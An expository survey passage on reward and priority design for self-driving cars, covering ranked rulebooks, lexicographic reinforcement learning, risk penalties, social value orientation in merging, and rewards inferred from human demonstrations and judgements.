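| D: cross the line and swing wide | no | yes | no | longest |

Suppose not getting blocked ranks highest, path length ranks lowest, and the rules on the line and clearance rank between them, with neither above the other. Path D beats A because it does better on blockage, which outranks the line and length, the only rules on which D is worse. Path C beats D because it is shorter and otherwise the same. B and C are incomparable because they tie on blockage, B is worse on clearance, and C is worse on the line.

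The manufacturer can resolve the conflict by ranking one of the two rules above the other. If the line rule ranks higher, the order from best to worst is B, C, D, A. If the clearance rule ranks higher, it is C, D, B, A. When nuTonomy's planner encountered a stationary vehicle, it stayed in its lane and passed close by under the first ranking, and crossed the line under the second. With oncoming traffic, a top-ranked rule against collisions would exclude C and D until the road was clear.

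When every rule ranks above or below every other, the comparison becomes a dictionary-style ordering, which no utility function can represent if the quantities are continuous. Rules that share a rank can still trade off against each other, and Censi and colleagues let designers merge them into a weighted sum. A rulebook therefore still allows weights, but only within a rank. In one test, changing such a weight altered where the car changed lanes before a junction.

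A ranking can also make a contestable moral choice look like a technical one. In another test, the planner's car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two slow vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, too close for it to stop in time. One was in the car's lane, on the wrong side of the road, and the other was in the oncoming lane. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and the impact was gentler. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there harder. Censi and colleagues say that this second ranking captures the idea behind RSS, though a passenger might well prefer the gentler crash.

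NuTonomy's production cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. They think human safety clearly belongs at the top and that everything below it is open to debate. They also think public discussion and regulation should settle the rankings that concern safety and liability. Regulators sometimes intervene after the fact, as in the recalls over traffic law described later.

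### Do people agree with the rankings?

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) asked annotators which of two drives they preferred, using 92 traffic scenarios with several possible drives each. The team then compared a rulebook, which they had written without looking at the data, with simple machine-learning models.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses the same judgements to test a larger rulebook. It sorts 19 rules into seven groups, so that a designer can reorder whole groups instead of choosing among more than 10³⁵ possible orders of individual rules. The default order puts avoiding collisions first, then staying on the correct part of the road, keeping a distance from other road users, driving predictably, and taking precautions against possible future danger. Progress and comfort come last.

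This rulebook agreed with 80.9% of the crowd's preferences, compared with 82.3% for the best learned model from 2021. The typical annotator agreed with the crowd about 84% of the time. That is a good result for a method that needs no training data. But Chang and colleagues had to leave progress and comfort out of the test because of limits in the data. They reason that adding these two lowest-ranked groups could not make the result worse, because they would only break ties. Without progress, though, the test does not measure how much delay people would accept for a little more safety.

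When they chose the best order of groups separately for each scenario, with collisions always first, agreement rose to 86.0%. They picked each order to fit the same judgements they scored it on, so 86.0% is the most that reordering could achieve. The remaining 14% must come from differences between annotators or from the rules themselves. The way a rule is defined does affect the results. When they applied the rule about the correct side of the road to only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline, 69 preferences changed.

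In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default rule order favoured swerving to keep more distance from them. Most people wanted the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Predictability mattered more to them than clearance, and a better rule might depend on who came too close to whom.

Conflicts between rules are also common. Chang and colleagues ran two simple driving programs through simulated scenarios while a search algorithm looked for failures, and the programs broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs. The team grades each run by adding up penalties for the broken rules, and a rule's penalty doubles for each rule ranked below it. In a rulebook with four rules, a collision might count 8, a lower-ranked offence 4, and two minor ones 1 each. Since 8 is more than 4 + 1 + 1, no combination of lesser offences outweighs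 a collision. A weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking in this way as long as each rule is scored only as kept or broken, not by degree.

### Learning with ranked objectives

A rulebook compares finished paths, but a learning car has to choose actions from uncertain estimates of what will follow. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) build a ranking into the learning itself with a method called Pr-IQN, which puts safety first, followed by risk (near misses and short distances), lane keeping, progress and comfort. (Their article shares the main title *Beyond Scalar Rewards* with the separate work that restates Hausner's theorem.)

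Pr-IQN builds on the Implicit Quantile Network (IQN), which predicts the whole spread of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. Pr-IQN makes a separate prediction for each objective and then chooses an action as follows:

1. For the highest objective, it constructs an ideal spread from the best value that any action achieves at each point, from the worst luck to the best.
2. It scores each action by how close its own spread comes to this ideal.
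3. If two scores differ by more than a tolerance ε, the better action wins, and no lower objective can reverse that result. Otherwise the two actions tie.
4. It discards the losers and compares tied actions on the next objective.
5. After the last objective, it picks at random among the survivors.

During training, the network also estimates future returns using only the actions that remain after this process, so it doesn't learn to expect fast progress from a manoeuvre it would reject as unsafe.

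The researchers trained simulated cars to cross junctions without traffic lights, using camera and laser data, and tested them on three junctions not used in training. Two of the three baselines, an ordinary IQN and an ensemble with as many outputs as Pr-IQN, learned from a weighted sum of the same objectives. The third predicted the objectives separately but chose actions by averaging the predictions. The table gives the percentages of drives that succeeded and that ended in a collision. Density is the amount of traffic as a share of the maximum.

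| Method | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, weighted sum | 73.7 / 24.8 | 51.3 / 47.2 | 43.4 / 53.8 |
| Ensemble, weighted sum | 70.4 / 27.2 | 53.2 / 45.1 | 49.8 / 48.5 |
| Separate predictions, averaged | 59.4 / 40.3 | 37.4 / 61.7 | 39.1 / 60.4 |
| Pr-IQN | 81.6 / 17.5 | 67.9 / 31.4 | 63.7 / 35.3 |

The gains are large, especially in heavy traffic, and the extra outputs alone cannot explain them, because the ensemble had those too. Still, a car that crashes on a third of its drives is far from usable, and each method had only three training runs. The experiment also compares the ranking with only one set of weights, so a better set might have closed much of the gap.

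The method of comparing actions mattered as much as the ranking of objectives. When the researchers kept the same ranking but judged actions by the average of their worst outcomes, a common measure of risk, success in the densest traffic fell to 22.4%. Using the ranking during training as well as while driving raised success by up to three percentage points and led to fewer cars leaving the road, but collisions rose by two to four points.

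### A hierarchy turned back into weights

Some of the same researchers had earlier tried a simpler method. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) arranges the objectives in levels and gives each level a quarter of the weight of the one above. Progress and risk share a weight of 1, driving style (speed and lane position) gets 0.25 and comfort gets 0.0625. Breaking a traffic rule subtracts 1. Reaching the goal adds at most 50, leaving the road subtracts 50, and a collision subtracts between 25 and 50 depending on speed.

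They deliberately ranked progress higher than it usually is in rulebooks. With a weighted sum, the car could learn to stand still if the weight on progress were very small.

The new element is the risk term, which turns the safe distances of RSS from a limit into a penalty that is greatest when two vehicles are about to touch and shrinks as the gap widens. Counting only longitudinal distance, a car at half the safe gap incurs about 78% of the full penalty, and a car at the whole safe gap about 6%. For vehicles on crossing paths, the penalty depends on the time to collision instead. A policy can therefore learn from close calls without crashing, which eases the problem of rare accidents that Mobileye's researchers described in 2016.

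Abouelazm and colleagues tested their reward with and without its risk term, again at junctions without lights. Including the term lowered the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points across three traffic densities. In the densest traffic, collisions fell from 62.7% to 38.8% and success rose from 36.3% to 48.4%. But the share of cars leaving the road rose from zero to 12.8%, which offset about half of the reduction in collisions. The researchers call this a necessary trade-off, though the risk term may simply have pushed cars away from other vehicles and off the road.

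This reward has the faults that the audit found, despite its hierarchy. A crash at top speed loses 50, the same amount that arrival earns, so if we ignore the smaller terms, driving scores the same as staying parked at a rate of one crash per 1.5 route lengths. The researchers chose not to penalise running out of time, so that cars would wait when necessary, but the term for driving style still subtracts at least 0.125 per step from a stationary car. Without discounting, waiting 200 steps behind a permanent obstacle loses as much as crashing into it very slowly. Their article opens with that problem.

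### How small a difference counts as a tie

A strict ranking has the opposite weakness. In the van example, suppose the clearance rule requires one metre. The car could pass now with 99 cm of clearance, or wait ten minutes for traffic to clear and pass with the full metre. If clearance ranks above progress, the car waits. The Pr-IQN paper warns that strict priorities could lead a car to stay put for a negligible gain in clearance. The tolerance ε exists to prevent this.

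The method is sensitive to the tolerance ε. In the densest traffic, Pr-IQN succeeded on 63.7% of drives with ε at 0.2 but on 45.5% with ε at 0.4, fewer than the ensemble with its weighted sum. The researchers report no results for a tolerance of zero, so the experiments don't show how a strictly ranked car would have driven.

Tolerances can also make preferences circular. Suppose the car has three ways past the van, and differences in clearance of up to 5 cm count as a tie:

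| Path | Clearance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 cm | 30 seconds |
| Medium | 96 cm | 15 seconds |
| Fast | 92 cm | none |

Medium ties with slow on clearance and beats it on delay. Fast beats medium in the same way. But slow beats fast, because their clearances differ by 8 cm, which is too much to count as a tie. No utility function can represent preferences that form a cycle like this, though few people would call these judgements sound.

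A procedure that eliminates options rank by rank, as Pr-IQN does, still reaches a decision. It drops the fast path because the slow path has clearly more clearance, and then it prefers medium to slow. If an oncoming car rules out the slow path, only medium and fast remain, and the procedure switches to fast. The car then passes closer to the van because it lost an option it was not going to take.

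A fixed limit, such as the minimum gap in RSS, avoids the circularity. The car takes the quickest path with enough clearance. The designer still has to choose the limit. At 90 cm the car takes the fast path, at 95 cm the medium one, and at 100 cm the slow one.

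## Merging and yielding: putting other drivers into the reward

With Mobileye's safe distances, a car changing lanes at 20 m/s may need a gap of 91 m, which rarely opens up on a busy motorway. People merge into smaller gaps because the driver behind usually slows down. Suppose traffic is moving at 10 m/s with 15 m between cars, and a car at the end of a slip road needs 25 m. If its planner predicts that everyone will hold their speed, the predicted gaps stay at 15 m and the car never merges. But if one driver slows by 1 m/s for ten seconds, the gap ahead of that driver grows to 25 m.

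Roboticists call this failure the *freezing robot problem*. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* describes it for robots among pedestrians. In complex enough surroundings, the planner treats every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Poor prediction is part of the cause, because a planner that is unsure where people will go has to avoid everywhere they might go, which soon leaves it no free space.

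*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that better prediction alone does not solve the problem, because even a robot that knew everyone's exact path would take evasive detours if its planner did not allow for people making room. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman concluded from experiments that a robot needs a model of cooperation to cross a dense crowd safely and efficiently.

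Excessive caution can also be dangerous. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of traffic incidents in California in which human drivers rear-ended the self-driving car in 57% of crashes. Many of these happened because the car did something the human did not expect.

### Planning with a model of the other driver

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave the planner a model of how people respond to the car. It chooses what to do as follows:

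1. It proposes a short sequence of steering and acceleration.
2. It predicts the other driver's response by finding the one that scores best under a reward function for human drivers.
3. It scores the combined result under the car's own reward function.
4. It adjusts the plan to raise that score, carries out the first step and starts again.

In symbols, the car looks for the plan *u* that maximises

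R_car(*u*, *h*(*u*))

where *h*(*u*) is the human response that scores best under R_human when the car follows plan *u*. A small change to the plan alters the car's score by

direct effect + (effect of the human's response on the score × change in that response)

A planner that treats other vehicles as obstacles does not account for how their drivers respond to the car, so it cannot find a merge that depends on another driver making room.

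The human reward function was a weighted sum of terms for the road edges, the lane centre, speed, heading and distance from the other car. The researchers inferred its weights from one person's driving in a simulator, using a method the next section explains. They also assumed that people can foresee the car's next few moves and choose the best reply. This assumption is much easier to compute with than a game in which each driver tries to outguess the other, but it makes the influence one-sided, with the person only responding to the car. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour from input signals* (2023) objects that merging drivers negotiate, communicating through acceleration, speed and position.

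Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner on ten people in a simple driving simulator. They added a term to the car's reward for a chosen effect on the human driver and used the planner to find actions that would produce it. When the term rewarded slowing the human down, the car pulled in front of people and they braked. When it rewarded getting the human into another lane, the car blocked two lanes and people moved towards the third. When it rewarded letting the human cross a junction first, the car backed up slightly, and significantly more people crossed ahead of it.

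The researchers had specified the effects but none of these manoeuvres. Backing up is a surprisingly clear signal, given that the program had no concept of signalling. But real people did not respond exactly as the model predicted, and each test involved only one human driver.

Drivers also differ, so one person's weights will not fit everyone. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018) therefore lets the car probe the other driver. Suppose the planner gives even odds that a driver is attentive. Attentive drivers brake 80% of the time when the car edges towards their lane, and distracted ones 20%. If this driver brakes, the probability that they are attentive rises to 80%. A bonus for reducing uncertainty makes the car edge over partly to learn whether the driver is attentive. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh (2020) describes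 the car abandoning the merge if the driver seems distracted. In the 2018 tests, probing worked significantly better than passive observation. But edging towards a distracted driver is risky, so the car would still need a separate safety limit.

People's responses also depend on how the other car behaves. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) modelled drivers' acceleration in a simulator as a linear function of the positions and motion of both cars. Drivers' responses differed significantly depending on whether the autonomous car yielded, did not yield or responded to the driver. A planner that relies on responses to a timid car could therefore misjudge what people will do once the car becomes assertive.

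### A weight on the other person's outcome

A car that can predict when people will brake can also take advantage of them. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) notes that such planners cut people off, or inch forward at junctions to go first. It proposes penalising the car for making the other driver worse off. With this penalty, the simulated car left more space when it merged in front of someone. The penalty also helped explain how real drivers behaved in highway recordings.

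Schwarting and colleagues take a related measure from psychology, *social value orientation*. It is an angle φ that states how much a driver weighs another person's outcome against their own:

score = cos(φ) × own outcome + sin(φ) × other's outcome

Suppose yielding delays me by 3 seconds and saves you 8. My score for yielding, relative to not yielding, is −3 cos(φ) + 8 sin(φ). It is positive when tan(φ) is more than 3/8, so I yield once φ exceeds about 21 degrees.

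| φ | Usual name | Score for yielding |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | competitive | −7.8 |
| 0° | egoistic | −3 |
| 45° | prosocial | +3.5 |
| 90° | altruistic | +8 |

A competitive driver would even lose 3 seconds to delay you by 8. A purely altruistic one would yield to anyone who gained anything from it, and would freeze at a busy junction as surely as the timid robot. The best angle for a car is therefore somewhere in between.

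For any fixed φ, this is a weighted sum, with tan(φ) as the weight on the other person relative to oneself. It also covers only two people. If five cars are waiting behind me and each loses 3 seconds when I yield, the other drivers lose 15 seconds in total and gain only 8. If I add up their outcomes, no angle between 0 and 90 degrees would make me yield.

### Estimating φ from motion

Schwarting and colleagues estimate a driver's φ from how the driver moves. For each candidate angle, their software predicts the paths that two drivers would take if each chose the best response to the other. The closer the predicted path is to the one the driver took, the higher the probability the software assigns to that angle. The rewards for things like speed and comfort come from recorded human driving.

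They tested the method on 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. The baseline predicted each driver's path as if the other vehicles were obstacles keeping to their lanes. Modeling the merge as a game between two egoistic drivers reduced the mean squared error in position by 5% compared with the baseline. Giving each driver the fixed φ that best suited that merge reduced it by 18%, and updating φ during the merge reduced it by 25%. Because the errors are squared, a 25% reduction means the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions shrank by only about 13%.

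In one merge, a driver already in the lane appeared egoistic at first and left too little space for the merging car. A few seconds later the driver dropped back, and the estimate of φ rose. Once the merging car was in, the driver closed the gap and the estimate fell again. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (Zhao, Sun and Wang, 2023) likewise describes a social preference that shifts during left turns across traffic. A quantity that changes this quickly is hardly a character trait. It may still help predict behavior, but the driver may also have been reacting to the other car's position or to what its driver had just done.

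### A pedestrian at the kerb

φ can also go into the reward that trains a car. Crosato, Wei and colleagues, in *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*, trained a simulated car to drive 30 m along a road that a pedestrian might cross. The car's own part of the reward gave 30 for arrival, −30 for a collision and a little for speed. The pedestrian's part was their walking speed while they crossed in front of the car.

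The researchers trained nine policies, with φ from 0 to 80 degrees, and tested each on the same 100 drives. None hit the pedestrian, though 100 drives are too few to rule out a collision rate of 2% or 3%. φ made little difference below about 30 degrees, because the car went ahead before the pedestrian could start to cross. At 80 degrees, the car stopped early for people who were crossing and also slowed down near people who were only walking along the pavement.

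Problems arose at intermediate values of φ. At 50 degrees, the car's acceleration wavered, the simulated pedestrian hesitated too, and the two sometimes reached a stand-off. The average time to arrive fell again once φ passed 60 degrees. The reward contained terms for both parties' progress but none for making the car's intentions clear, and a pedestrian may need that clarity more than a compromise.

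The 30-degree threshold does not carry over to other systems, because it depends on how the designer scales each person's outcome. The reward is also flawed because it counts the collision penalty in the car's own part, which cos(φ) shrinks. At 80 degrees, the penalty of 30 falls to about 5. A purely altruistic car would incur no direct penalty for hitting the pedestrian and would lose only the reward for the rest of the pedestrian's walk. Schwarting and colleagues avoid this by making safety a constraint on the paths instead of a term that φ can shrink.

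### Two people in linked simulators

Do drivers maximise a score at all? In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had each of nine pairs of people merge 110 times. The two participants could not see or hear each other. Both watched the same two cars from above, and each controlled one car's accelerator and brake. The cars were always on course to collide, and neither had right of way. Participants were told to keep to their starting speed but avoid a crash. The steering wheel vibrated when someone strayed too far from that speed, and a crash led to a 20-second wait. Of the 990 merges, 28 ended in a collision.

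Starting positions and speeds mostly decided who went first. The cars had different starting positions or speeds in ten of the eleven set-ups, and in five of those ten, the same car went first in every merge without a collision, whichever pair was driving. Differences between pairs mattered more when the cars were evenly matched, where the fitted model put the left driver's chance of going first between 24% and 54%, depending on the pair.

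Siebinga and colleagues therefore warn against labelling drivers "rude" or "courteous" from recorded traffic, where researchers don't control the starting positions. A driver who drops back may be kind, or may simply have been behind to begin with. The warning also applies to estimates of φ. The method of Schwarting and colleagues takes positions into account, but errors in its other assumptions about drivers can distort its estimates.

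The pedal data give more direct evidence about whether drivers maximise utility. Participants chose a level of acceleration, held it for a while and then switched abruptly to another, so a graph of their speed shows triangles. Many driver models assume that people continuously adjust their speed to minimise a squared difference from the speed they want, which would produce smooth curves. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers do not continuously maximise utility. The drivers seemed to *satisfice*, settling on a plan that was good enough and keeping to it until it no longer was.

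This is good evidence against those models but weaker evidence against utility functions. If changing a plan takes mental effort, a driver whose utility function penalizes that effort would also hold the pedal steady for a while. The utility axioms concern which options a person prefers, so a person can satisfy them without calculating anything from moment to moment. The finding still matters for a planner, because a human driver may not respond to a nudge from the car at first and then respond suddenly, while a smooth model predicts a small, immediate response.

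The task was also artificial. Unlike a real merge, it had no right-of-way rules, and participants saw the road from above. They had no outside reason to hurry, such as being late for work, so their personal priorities had little chance to affect their driving. Each participant also had 110 chances to learn the same partner's habits, which is rare on a motorway.

### Returning a favour

φ represents altruism but not reciprocity. Suppose you need to merge ahead of a self-driving car, and a minute ago you either let it in or pushed in front of it. If the two cars' current positions and speeds are the same in both cases, a car with φ fixed at 25 degrees treats you identically. If yielding would delay it by 3 seconds and save you 8, it yields either way. Plenty of people would yield only if you had let them in.

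Estimating the other driver's φ can even reverse reciprocity. The planner predicts that drivers will repeat their earlier behavior, so the car yields to a driver who has pushed in and goes ahead of one who has given way. If many cars drove like this, drivers would benefit from pushing in.

The designer can restore reciprocity by adding history to the state, meaning the information on which the reward and the policy depend. Let *m* be 1 if the other driver has just given way, −1 if they have just pushed in, and 0 if the two have not met. Then set

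φ = 25° + 15° × *m*

The car now yields to a considerate driver (40 degrees) and to a stranger (25 degrees), but not to someone who has just pushed in (10 degrees). It still has a single utility function over the whole drive. The designer has only added to the information the car stores, as with the clock that made squared delay work at the left turn.

The memory makes learning harder because, with three possible memories for each of five nearby cars, every arrangement of traffic has 3⁵ = 243 versions. The car also has to keep track of which vehicle is which and judge drivers' intentions, since a driver who left a gap may have been generous or distracted. If it mistakes a clumsy driver for a pushy one, it retaliates against someone who meant no harm, and two cars with this rule could keep punishing each other. A designer could let φ rise after a favour but never fall, though pushing in would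 then carry no penalty.

A selfish driver might also return favours because doing so brings more favours later. In that case, the car's policy needs the history as an input, but its reward can stay the same. This works between neighbours who meet every morning, but two strangers on a motorway will probably never meet again. And if the scoring stops when the merge ends, any later favour doesn't count.

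### Responding within the encounter

A car can respond to what the other driver is doing at that moment without remembering past favours. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this with 50 New York drivers in virtual reality. At junctions without traffic lights, participants met three versions of a self-driving car. The first used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide whether to go, and kept reconsidering while it slowed down. The second was meant to yield and approached the junction at a slow, constant speed. The third drove straight through.

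Participants found the responsive car the least stressful and the one that never yielded the most stressful. The creeping car made them hesitate most. One said it looked "a little bit too hesitant", and another called it "pushy aggressive". Some found the car that never yielded easy to deal with, because it was obvious they should wait.

The creeping car never clearly stopped to let anyone through, so the experiment provides little evidence about unmistakable yielding. The responsive car was also the only one trained on human encounters, and participants rated it the most familiar, so its familiar style may have mattered as much as its responsiveness. When Yang and colleagues asked how people decide whether to yield, 46 of the 50 mentioned who arrives first. Only four mentioned the legal rule of giving way to the right when two cars arrive together. A car that follows this rule exactly could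 therefore surprise most of the people it meets.

### Thanks, turns and reputation

Some courtesies between drivers barely affect the score for a single encounter. Suppose two cars from lane A and two from lane B must pass through a bottleneck, two seconds apart. If they alternate, A, B, A, B, their delays are 0, 2, 4 and 6 seconds, or 12 in total. If both cars from lane A go first, the total is still 12, but lane B's share rises from 8 seconds to 10. A driver who weighs everyone's delay equally therefore has no reason to prefer taking turns. The reward would need a term for fairness between the lanes, and the car would have to remember who went last. The Gigaflow drivers learned to alternate where lanes join, although their reward gave them no reason to value fairness.

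A wave of thanks affects how the other driver feels, and perhaps how they treat the next car. It saves no time and usually comes after the merge, so a reward that covers only the merge gives it no value. If the designer adds a bonus for flashing the lights in thanks, the car may learn to flash them at everyone, including drivers who did not let it in.

Reputation takes even longer to form. A human driver is usually anonymous, but people can recognise a robotaxi and learn how its whole fleet tends to behave. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) put people through repeated encounters with a simulated car that planned its moves to make them slow down. This worked at first, but by the end online participants were passing the car significantly more often on the highway and at the junction. At a roundabout, they had rarely yielded from the start. *A Unified Framework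 for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) explains that people learned to ignore the car's manoeuvres or to anticipate and avoid them.

A planner that scores each encounter separately gets no reward for preserving its influence over the next one. A participant in Yang and colleagues' study described meeting Waymo cars at blind, hilly junctions in San Francisco, where both sides would stop and wait for up to 30 seconds. Gestures and eye contact didn't work, so the participant usually went first.

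## Learning the reward from drivers and judges

Someone facing a Waymo car across a blind junction usually knows when to go, but would struggle to write down the rule. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) treats good driving as an example of the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. People can still show how they drive, and they can usually pick the better of two drives. Engineers have used these demonstrations and comparisons to learn a reward that they could not write themselves.

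### Inferring weights from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with recorded driving and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Sadigh and colleagues obtained their model of human drivers in this way. The maximum-entropy version assumes that people choose better paths more often, but not always. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives the assumption as

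probability of a path ∝ e^(return of that path)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A path whose return is one point higher is therefore about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose engineers record 100 drivers at the left turn from the earlier example. Twenty wait, 60 edge forward and 20 go at once. The method then runs as follows:

1. Describe each path by its *features*, here delay and risk. Waiting is (60, 0), edging is (35, 6) and going is (0, 10).
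2. Guess a weight for each feature, say −0.05 per second of delay and −0.3 per unit of risk. The returns are −3 for waiting, −3.55 for edging and −3 for going.
3. Turn the returns into probabilities. With these weights, 39% of drivers should wait, 22% edge and 39% go.
4. Compare averages. The predicted drivers have an average delay of 31.1 seconds and an average risk of 5.2. The real ones have 33 and 5.6.
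5. Adjust the weights to close the gap, and repeat until the averages match.

The real drivers accepted more delay and more risk than the guess predicted, so the algorithm shrinks both penalties. The averages still don't match when the penalties reach zero. They match only when both penalties become rewards, at about +0.1 per second of delay and +0.6 per unit of risk, as if drivers enjoyed waiting and danger. These values reproduce the 20, 60 and 20 drivers almost exactly.

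The features are at fault. As before, no pair of penalties on delay and risk favours edging, so the algorithm has to turn them into bonuses. With squared delay as a feature, the same procedure arrives at

return = −0.0051 × (delay² + 360 × risk)

which fits the 100 drivers equally well and has sensible signs. The two rewards differ at an empty junction, where the first would pay the car to sit still for a minute.

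Recordings from empty junctions would rule out the first reward, but no amount of data narrows the choice to one. Koev notes that infinitely many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero for everything. The maximum-entropy assumption rules out the zero reward, which would predict random driving. It cannot rule out rewards that differ only by the standard form of reward shaping, because such shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. Nor does it separate how much people care from how consistently they choose. Doubling the penalties in the last formula raises the predicted share of edging from 60% to 82%, so a small penalty may mean that drivers hardly mind the risk or that they judge it erratically.

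### Aurora's ranked paths

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, builds its driving software on this idea, according to the company's own account (Bagnell 2024, *AI Alignment*). Many times a second, the software proposes a broad set of paths the truck could physically follow, ranks them, and starts on the best. The ranking function gives each path a reward that depends on the scene. Aurora trains this function on expert human driving so that the paths the experts took come out as the most probable.

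A car that always takes the top-ranked path doesn't reproduce the spread of human choices. At the left turn it would edge forward every time, although 40% of the drivers did something else.

Bagnell concedes that experts make mistakes in situations they have never faced, such as traffic coming the wrong way on a motorway. Aurora therefore writes some requirements by hand, for example that the truck must not leave the roadway or avoid one collision by causing another. Where demonstrations are missing or uninformative, annotators label the behaviour they want in simulated tests. The description includes no test results, so it is hard to tell how much of the truck's good behaviour comes from the learned reward and how much from the hand-written rules.

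If most recorded drivers exceed the speed limit on an empty road, a reward fitted to them will score speeding highest. Selecting careful drivers helps, but the algorithm cannot distinguish a habit worth copying from a bad one that is equally common. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* that inferred rewards depend on large, high-quality data sets and often generalise poorly.

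### Calm and aggressive drivers in one data set

If half of all drivers slow to 15 m/s for a merging car and the other half speed up to 25 m/s, a policy that copies them by minimising squared error learns to drive at 20 m/s. No driver chose that speed, and it may keep the policy's car level with the merging one. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) criticise direct copying for this averaging in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They say that models that learn the whole range of behaviour avoid the average but mostly produce whatever is most frequent.

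Koev tested inverse reinforcement learning on such a mixture. The thesis uses three simulated drivers trained to cross a junction without traffic lights. Their social value orientations (the angle from the previous section) are 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Koev pooled equal shares of their driving and fitted a single reward to it. The first four rows of the table show the original drivers and the result.

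| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic original, 0° | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Prosocial original, 45° | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Altruistic original, 90° | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Learned from the mixture | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Mixture, steered to 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Mixture, steered to 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Mixture, steered to 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% |

The learned driver arrived on only 24% of drives, compared with 41% across the three original drivers, so it was not simply an average of them. On a simpler grid, the driver that was learned from a mixture stopped before the junction and never crossed, even when there was no traffic.

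To get a usable driver out of the mixture, Koev separates two parts of the reward. The individual part covers the car's own progress, speed and arrival. The social part rewards slowing down for nearby traffic and penalises making others brake. The designer chooses an angle α, and training adds the penalty

average of [learned reward − λ × (cos α × individual + sin α × social)]²

where λ scales the designer's target. The last three rows show that this can draw quite different drivers from the same data.

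None of them is fit for a road, though even the originals crashed on at least a quarter of their drives. The originals were also programs optimising known rewards, so the thesis doesn't show how well the method would distinguish between real people. And the designer has to write both parts of the reward by hand, which learning from drivers was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another approach is to sort the drives by style and infer a reward for each group. Koev objects that sorting doesn't settle which reward the car should use. Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the carmaker Li Auto, choose the style first, then train their system, TrajHF, on a small collection of drives in that style. For each scene, TrajHF generates several paths and reinforces those that are closer than average to the path the driver took. An imitation term keeps this training from degrading the system's general driving.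 Although the paper's title mentions human feedback, the reward measures only closeness to a recorded path. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises TrajHF for matching style without explicitly considering safety.

### Asking judges to compare

A judge can recognise a good response to an emergency that no recorded driver handled well. The usual model of such judgements has the same form as the maximum-entropy assumption, with only two options:

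probability of preferring A to B = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A's reward is 1.1 points higher than B's, judges should choose A about three times in four. R can depend on everything in the clip, so it doesn't have to be a weighted sum, but the model assumes that every drive can be ranked on one scale. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally often, the model gives all three the same reward and treats the cycle as noise.

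Waymo has published similar judgements in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which collects 4,021 stretches of driving, each 20 seconds long, from situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. For particular moments, expert labellers scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. A planner's Rater Feedback Score depends on how closely its path matches the rated paths.

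Xu and colleagues argue that formulas like NAVSIM's fail in such situations. Time to collision is hard to measure for a flock of birds, and the formula heavily penalises a car for partly leaving the road, even though this may be the right way to avoid an emergency. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists recent planners with scores of about 7.8.

Judgements can also train a planner. *VL-DPO* (2026) describes a planner that learned from a vision-language model, an AI system that handles both images and text, which compared pairs of paths. The planner's Rater Feedback Score rose by 11.9%. Imitating the path that people had rated highest came within about 4% of the final score, so most of the gain did not require comparisons.

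Training on preferences alone is prone to instability and drift, according to *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026). To address this, the paper adds a conventional reward with four hand-set weights that balance driving style against safety.

Short clips also leave out much of what matters about a trip. In a five-second clip, a car waiting behind a van looks the same whether the wait will last ten seconds or ten minutes. Judges can rate each cautious moment as sensible without ever seeing that the car arrived half an hour late. To rate how reliably a car arrives on time, they would have to watch whole journeys, which takes far longer.

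### Rewards written by language models

Hazra and colleagues use GPT-4 to write reward functions as program code and people to judge the resulting driving. They start with 16 reward functions and train a simulated car on each. Ten volunteers then each watch 20 pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds. For each pair, they choose the better drive or call a tie, and tick boxes for what was good or bad. The Elo system, which is also used to rate chess players, converts their choices into scores. GPT-4 uses the feedback to revise rewards that scored well, either changing one term or combining terms from two rewards. Volunteers then judge cars trained on the new rewards, and the cycle runs for seven generations.

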